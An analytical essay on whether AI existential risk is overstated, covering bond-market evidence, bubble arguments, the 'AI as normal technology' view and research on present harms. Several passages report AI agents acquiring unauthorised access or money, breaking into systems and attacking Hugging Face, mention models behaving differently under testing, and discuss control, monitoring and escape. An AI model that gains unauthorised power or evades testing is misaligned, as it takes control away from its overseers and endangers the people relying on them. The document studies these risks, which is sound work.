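At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues compared this with a simple model of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They assumed that its yearly chance of arriving rose from 2% to 4%, and that it had a 15% chance of killing everyone if it arrived. The 30-year real rate in the model was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrived. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years would have added 6.5 percentage points. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within a decade.

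This is the best market-based case for thinking it too early to believe in the danger, because it covers catastrophe as well as profit. But it is much stronger against some beliefs than others. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out at a little over 1% a year. On its own, that would add only about one percentage point to the interest rate, a change that ordinary economic news could easily hide. The model's rate also mainly reflects how soon investors expect the world to change, and barely depends on whether AI is safe. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from zero to 100%, the 30-year rate went from 5.8% to 6.3%.

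### Rates have risen since

Long-term real rates are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues wrote. By mid-August 2026 the American 30-year rate was around 3%, near an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The 10-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*).

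In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the 30-year rate. The actual rise is large enough to reflect such an expectation, but it has several other possible causes. The investors and analysts Robertson interviewed blamed government deficits, expected increases in central-bank rates, strong growth and heavy bond sales by the technology companies themselves. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and their peers had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by then, double the total for all of 2025. Such borrowing pushes up rates whether or not lenders expect superintelligence. In March, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, Halperin attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought the rate was still far too low for investors to expect what people in San Francisco expect from AI.

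### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI news. Their first version covered models released in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed around each date. A bond's yield is the yearly return it offers at its current price, so the yield falls when the price rises.

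If the interest-rate argument is right, an unexpectedly good AI model should raise long-term yields, whether investors think it brings wealth or extinction closer. Instead, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around 17 releases, forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI, and around the other 13 they pushed it back. The clear falls in yields came around the first group. To test whether this was luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Changes as extreme as those around the 17 releases turned up about 0.7% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time in a window of 30. A second test, which makes no assumption about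 how the companies time their releases, gave 3% and 12% for the same windows. The effect is probably real, but the sample is small.

The reason yields fell is much less clear. In a simple model like Chow's, falling yields imply that investors either expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome, whether extinction or limitless abundance, had become less likely. To explain the whole effect, their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome would have had to fall by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or nearly 3 points over all 30. It is hard to see why a surprisingly good AI model would make both extinction and abundance less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the economic model's assumptions implausible.

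Extinction also cannot be the only explanation for the change in bond prices. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after an extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction would move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio did change for long-dated bonds.

Other economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default. Yields might also fall if AI makes shareholders richer while workers, fearing for their wages, put more money into safe bonds.

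Two papers by Caleb Maresca show how much depends on such assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) argued that households would race to own wealth before AI took over most work, and that this would push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. In the second paper, according to a newsletter from the financial news company Blockworks, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found, as Andrews and Farboodi report, that yields fell when companies released closed models and rose when they released models that anyone could download.

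Events in the autumn of 2026 did not settle whether hopes for AI had been holding rates up. If they had, bad news for AI should have brought rates down.

| Episode | News about AI | What yields did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 model releases, 2022–2025 | Faster progress than expected | Fell | Andrews and Farboodi |
| 15 October 2026 | An "AI scare" | Fell | Yardeni |
| First week of November 2026 | AI shares sold off | Hardly moved | Brooks |
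| November 2026 as a whole | AI shares sold off | Real yields rose | 金融界 |

Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, found the October fall in yields remarkable because two reports that day had shown higher inflation than expected, which normally raises yields. Three weeks later, Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treated another fall in AI shares as a natural experiment. Long-term yields did not drop with the shares, so he attributed their earlier rise to government debt. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reports that inflation-protected bonds around the world lost 1.91% in November, much more than ordinary government bonds, which means that real yields rose as AI shares fell. A single day, week or month proves little, but these episodes give no sign of a steady link between AI news and interest rates.

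### Could investors simply be wrong?

Chow and colleagues defend the market's judgement with two examples. After the *Challenger* disaster, stock market investors seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any official finding. In 1954, after American hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although lithium's use in the bombs was secret.

In both cases, traders who worked out the truth could profit from it quickly. Someone who expects transformative AI in ten years, however, has to bet against government bonds and hold that bet, perhaps through years of losses, while clients ask for their money back. If the catastrophe comes suddenly, the bet never pays, because interest rates have no time to rise first. Most people with strong views about AI also have too little money to move the price of government bonds.

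Another problem is that the formula treats "economic growth" as one thing, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, that people who expect to be rich may still save if AI keeps producing new goods they badly want to buy. That exception does not apply to extinction, but people who fear extinction may also keep saving because they will need the money if they are wrong.

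Chow and colleagues advised readers who disagreed with the market to bet that interest rates would rise. A fund of very long-dated bonds loses roughly 20% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. The 30-year real rate has risen by about 1.4 points since then, so such a fund would have lost more than a quarter of its value, before counting interest. Anyone who took the advice has probably made money, but cannot tell whether AI caused the rise in rates.

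### The bubble and the talk of doom

Some critics instead see the boom as a sign that the fear is unfounded. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that a speculative bubble has inflated the case for existential risk. He calls AI chips "digital lettuce", a phrase from the economist David McWilliams, because they lose their value quickly. In his view, trillions of dollars were going into this hardware while revenues lagged and no net jobs appeared. OpenAI was then valued at $300 billion despite losing $13.5 billion a year, and he attributes that valuation to the expected worth of data about billions of people's behaviour. He thinks talk of extinction distracts the public from the power that a few companies are gathering.

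A year later, the part about revenue looks weak. Anthropic's revenue has risen sharply, and most of it comes from customers who pay to use its models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the value lies in their data. But fast-growing revenue doesn't rule out a bubble, and Anthropic is still losing money. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) warns that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending.

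El Louadi also argues that progress was slowing. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose nearly fivefold. The gains shrank because the test had become too easy. By 2024 the best models were already answering about nine questions in ten correctly, so their scores had little room to rise. Models have continued to improve quickly since he wrote, and the agents that got around website security in 2026 do not fit his description of "narrow, statistically trained artefacts".

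El Louadi himself traces the fear to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about recursive self-improvement, so even a real bubble could not be its origin. Money may help explain why so many people have now heard the argument, but it has no bearing on whether Good was right.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks instead that fear of AI attracts investment. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He says venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. He does not accuse Coxon of a marketing stunt. He thinks at least some people in these companies sincerely believe what they say, and he accepts that AI carries many real risks.

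Marcus's claim has some historical support. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic listed fear of dangerous AI among their motives, and a warning that a technology could end the world also advertises its power. But Anthropic's fast-growing sales gave investors a simpler reason to put money into it. Warnings and funding may also rise together because an impressive new model encourages both. And fear can cost the companies money. Brooks connects the sell-off in early November with worries about tighter rules and permits for data centres. One could test the claim by comparing funding in the weeks after prominent warnings with funding in other weeks, much as Andrews and Farboodi did with bond yields and model releases.

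The warnings could be true even if Marcus is right about the money. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter helped bring in the first government money for the research, $6,000, and six years later the bombs existed. Marcus has separate reasons for doubting extinction by 2030. He does not believe machines are trying to take over, and he has never seen a convincing account of how they would kill every last person.

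### Two cases for calm that contradict each other

The argument from everyday use and the bubble argument both conclude that concern about existential risk is premature, but their premises conflict. In the first, AI is powerful and useful, and years of peaceful use show that its power is benign. In the second, AI is too weak to be dangerous and investors have overpaid for it. Evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so a sceptic can't combine them into a stronger case.

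A careful sceptic could argue that either the AI boom is real and AI has proved safe, or the boom is hollow and AI can't do much harm. This argument is valid, but each half needs its own support. Suppose someone thinks the boom is 70% likely to be real, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it is real and 1% if it is hollow. Her overall estimate is 7.3%. If she sees excellent sales figures and becomes 90% confident that the boom is real, her estimate rises to 9.1%. To lower it, she would need evidence that people can control very capable systems, which sales figures don't provide.

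The choice between "real" and "hollow" also leaves out the common case where a technology works but its investors lose money. Many British investors lost heavily in the railway mania of the 1840s, but the railways still transformed the country.

### What a crash would show

The cause of a collapse in AI shares would determine whether it undermined concern about existential risk, though many people would assume that it did. Robertson quotes Matt King, the founder of the research firm Satori Insights, who expects real yields to keep rising until they cut off the borrowing behind them. A crash of that kind would show that borrowing had become too expensive. Tighter rules for data centres could also cause a crash, without revealing anything about what the systems would have done. Fierce competition could wipe out the companies' profits while their models became cheaper, better and more widely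 used, in which case the danger might even grow.

A crash ought to reassure people only if it happens because new models have stopped improving despite much larger budgets. That lack of improvement would be evidence that dangerous systems were further away than Coxon and Hubinger fear, but researchers could see it in the models' performance without looking at share prices.

Halperin thinks AI may well follow the path of the dot-com boom, with fast growth now and more radical changes perhaps 20 years away. Technology shares on the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of their value between March 2000 and October 2002. The number of people online kept rising throughout, and several of the companies now building AI data centres survived the crash or started soon after it.

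A crash in AI investment would probably slow AI down, since companies would buy fewer chips and train fewer large models. Suppose it delayed superintelligence from 2032 to 2040. The chance of a catastrophe in the 2030s would fall, but the chance of one ever happening would stay about the same unless researchers used the eight years to learn how to control such a system. They might have less money for that work, because companies short of cash tend to cut research that brings in no revenue.

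## The view that slow adoption leaves time

A crash would give researchers extra time by accident. Some sceptics think society has decades in any case, because people and organisations change slowly however fast AI improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

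"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and it expects AI to redefine most work eventually. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate species with a will of its own. It argues that people can keep control of AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Even a "normal" technology can be unpredictable and do a great deal of harm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that most observers did not foresee AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, while the election manipulation that many people feared had not appeared. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not their view of the dangers. In his summary, the things they regard as normal include bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an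 early period of "safety chaos".

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into four stages. The table combines the definitions in their essay with slides from Narayanan's talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
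| Innovation | Companies build products with those methods | Trials of whether a product helps professionals | A product that usually works is not yet reliable |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use a product | Surveys | Users have to learn the tool and its risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads and deepens, and organisations, laws and customs change to fit | Economic statistics | Reorganising a firm or changing a law takes years |

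A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. The next language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

Slow adoption also holds back innovation, because many products improve only through use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data for further improvement. But that loop took more than two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

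Delays are longest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they are likely to commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are harder to trust because tests can miss their faults. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already found.

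Even without such dangers, firms may need to reorganise before they benefit from AI. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

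### How deeply people use AI

If AI is following the same path, wide use should come well before large economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor report that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

More recent surveys show the same gap between trying AI and depending on it. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. About a quarter have, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Because the survey counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each, it may understate how many people work for a company that uses AI.

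Gallup instead surveys employees every quarter. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), it reported that in the third quarter 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey asks companies about results, and in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. All three surveys depend on what people know and choose to report. A firm may also use AI heavily without earning higher profits if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers.

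The labour market has changed little too. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory ranked occupations by exposure to AI, combining what language models could do in theory with what people used Claude for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations, but they did find some signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people for those jobs.

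For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said AI saved them about 3% of their working time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 2%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks well, so the study is much better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

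The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress, thinks official adoption is the wrong thing to measure. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital having decided to adopt it. It also describes how Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down, then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

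These examples weaken the claim that dangerous uses always spread slowly. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still reject its answer, and so gives up much less control than a hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs. The surveys and labour studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economic change has been slow so far. They do not show that it will stay slow, because the hardest part of adoption may become easier as agents learn to fit themselves into existing work.

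### Capability and power

The argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is its ability to change the world, which also depends on what people let it control. A system might know enough to run a drug trial, but it could not run one unless people allowed it to experiment on patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They break the fear of losing control into two steps, from greater capability to greater power and from greater power to catastrophe. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, by methods such as giving it only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its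 actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices plunge.

They also expect the adoption process to screen out unsafe systems. A robot that ignored traffic laws because its owner wanted paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Businesses have a reason to be careful, because unreliable products lose customers. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and pulled ahead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise shut down.

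The filter works less well for a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem, and say developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. Companies also have less commercial incentive to make a product safe when customers cannot see the harm or trace it to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor say this of social media, where market pressure did little for safety. It may also apply to an AI laboratory whose mistakes would mainly harm outsiders.

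OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a more direct test, because some of its agents gained access or money that nobody had given them. Better access controls might have prevented some of this, but the cases show that a capable system can gain more power without anyone granting it, so preventing this takes constant work.

How hard that work becomes depends partly on whether AI can outwit the people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025. The tie is consistent with the prediction about forecasting, but another year of similar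 progress would refute it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse bad requests has limited value. Email filters and secure browsers protect people no matter who wrote the message. A company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI to design them.

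They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Such a policy could include licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and that falling costs would force governments to keep tightening the restrictions. They also argue that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few companies, so that one stolen model or shared flaw could do enormous damage.

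Narayanan and Kapoor still support acting now, through early-warning systems, mandatory reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They think these measures would help even if they are wrong about AI's future. Their doubts are mainly about whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk and how much priority it deserves. They call it "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and they worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power.

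Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements removed the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were sure of safety, as many did in the first weeks of COVID-19. The asteroid example partly supports that reply. Astronomers gave YR4 high priority because they could not yet rule out an impact.

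Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that a policy suited to their forecast may be wrong if the other forecast proves correct. For example, releasing open-weight models gives more people the tools to defend themselves, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. For now they would cautiously allow such releases, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

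### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out an updated position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capabilities. They see alignment as one of several defences and consider resilience the most neglected.

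Kapoor and colleagues distinguish this position from two others. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what is wrong with both views. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years, so someone has to work out how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

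The biggest change concerns recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it might be possible but treated the speed of research as "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research, to provide early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote. The shift was gradual, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already called for early-warning systems in another 2025 essay.

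In 2025 they stressed that keeping control of AI would not require drastic intervention, but they now say that adapting to it will require "dramatic institutional change". The two statements are compatible, because a society might keep control of AI and still need to rebuild its schools, courts and hospitals. But the newer statement is much less reassuring for anyone who hoped that "normal" meant governments could wait.

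### Dangers that do not need adoption

Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. For example, AI cannot misdirect a country's trains until a railway has installed it. But a terrorist or hacker can use a model to do harm as soon as they have a copy of it or access to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to Thompson, they explain that slow adoption is their argument about jobs, not misuse. For misuse, they consider whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that search software for security flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. AI can supply information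 for engineering a pathogen, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to get.

But defenders have to adopt new defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that institutions adopt things slowly. Suppose an AI model gains a new hacking ability, a downloadable model gains it six months later, and a hospital needs three years to replace its vulnerable software. Even if the hospital starts as soon as the first model appears, it will be exposed to attacks using the downloadable model for two and a half years. Narayanan and Kapoor name hospitals, schools and power grids among the poorly defended targets, say that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and call the US government's work on resilience underwhelming. Slow adoption may therefore increase the risk of misuse.

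The other main objection is that a dangerous system could act before it had any customers. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article the two camps wrote together in Asterisk in November 2025, reports that the forecasters who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The laboratories can use a new model for that work immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. The AI Futures Project also counts governments and armed forces among the early users that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

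*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the same objection more generally. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI. A company in a race may also tolerate errors that it would normally make no business sense to accept, and a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

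Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that AI cannot remove the limits on its power by redesigning itself, because many of those limits lie outside it. A better algorithm does not give a system access to a power station or a supply of pathogens. They also think secure infrastructure and monitoring can contain an escaped agent, as they can a human attacker. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against a superintelligence.

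Much of this dispute depends on how much a system could do through a computer network. Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits would give society time if the system needed years of cooperation from people who could refuse, but they would be much weaker if it could break into enough systems, or pay or deceive enough people. OpenAI's agents have broken into systems without authorisation, though on a far smaller scale than anything that would threaten civilisation.

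Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. Some of OpenAI's incidents count against this part of their theory, because they happened during training or evaluation. Even when the claim is true, it may leave little time, because a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff start using it for real work, which could be decades before society fully adopts AI.

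### A clean record from shallow use

Slow adoption also weakens the argument that four years of mass use have shown AI to be safe. More than a billion people use it, but most give it little control over anything important. If few power grids, banks or armies depend on AI, those four years provide little evidence about what would happen if many did.

The earlier calculation with Bayes's rule lowered a 10% estimate of the risk to about 9.1%, partly by assuming that systems capable of causing a catastrophe would have had a 50% chance of doing so by now. If shallow use had given them so few opportunities that the chance was just 10%, the estimate would fall only to about 9.8%.

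A sceptic can argue both that AI has spread slowly into important work and that its record so far is clean, but each argument limits the other. The slower the spread, the weaker the clean record is as evidence of safety. Deeper adoption would provide a better test, but by then many more people would depend on the systems being tested.

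## The view that present harms should come first

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power than about superintelligence, partly because they expect AI to change society slowly. Others put the same problems first without relying on a forecast. They say that AI is already hurting people, that governments could reduce much of the harm now, and that talk of extinction makes that harder. They can hold this view without thinking that the long-run risk is zero, like the health minister who accepted Hubinger's 10% but kept his staff working on malaria.

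"Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios in *Wharton's Mollick* (Mills, 2026), but he fears that it is "stealing all the attention" from AI's other harms and its benefits. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He also says that AI is damaging schools, although it could become a tutor for every child, and that it could improve health care in ways less dramatic than curing cancer.

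AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, also says it takes long-term risks seriously, but its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to prioritising superintelligence over everything else. The paper's main concern is the imbalance of power between companies, governments and the people their systems affect. Its examples include discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation and the working conditions of people who train AI.

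The science writer Philip Ball is much more sceptical of existential risk. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) calls for urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes further harms from data centres, military AI and the power of companies such as Palantir, whose software governments use for surveillance.

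Ball's deeper objection, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is to the way people discuss AI. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. He also thinks the usual language shifts blame from companies to machines, as when news reports said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He concludes that the AI was not out of control, because staff could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. He is right that the company was responsible, but an off switch gives little protection when nobody is watching, and carelessness at AI companies is much of what Coxon complained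 about.

The two sets of concerns also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so no single fear dominated. Centralised power could belong on either side's list, because AlgorithmWatch treats it as a present harm and a permanent worldwide tyranny would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

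Mollick's word "stealing" implies that attention to extinction reduces attention to other harms, which is a factual claim separate from the claim about priority. The reduction might occur in people's minds, in newspapers and legislatures, or in foundation budgets, and the evidence differs for each.

### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 different people for three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

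Hoes and Gilardi showed participants in three groups five headlines each, with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's about immediate harms and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the tone the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

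The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and some would look true by luck. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
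| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
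| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about present harms. In February they raised concern about both. In May concern about present harms fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one per category. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

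Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about the same, although extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. A ten-point scale may be too narrow to show the difference.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a frightening story makes readers worry less about other dangers. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have limited budgets. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. In the university's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come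 at the expense of present ones.

Campaigners may do better by talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings about extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Ten months later, Coxon's post reached an audience that earlier warnings had not.

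### Newspapers and legislatures

Before 2026, extinction was a minor theme in press coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used an AI model to extract the negative effects that each article mentioned. Societal risks ranked first of six categories, existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. The sample omits many paywalled articles, but it gives little support to the idea that extinction had crowded out other concerns about AI, even though the period included the open letters of 2023.

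The coverage in September 2026 was different. Within three days of Coxon's post, an Axios headline described a Congress "gripped by AI panic" (Solender, 2026). Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined the warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

The same timing also supports the explanation that people who already distrusted the industry may have been readier to believe Coxon. In that case, anger about present harms helped the extinction story spread. According to Fortune (2026), most Americans had turned against data centres by March, and by September 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also notes that the public was souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became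 a mainstream subject. Polls from before September cannot show whether the extinction story then weakened that anger.

Laws are a better test than headlines because they take up legislators' time and bind companies. American states had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. States also passed 28 laws on data centres. By contrast, only Illinois was close to enacting a full safety law for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from such a law.

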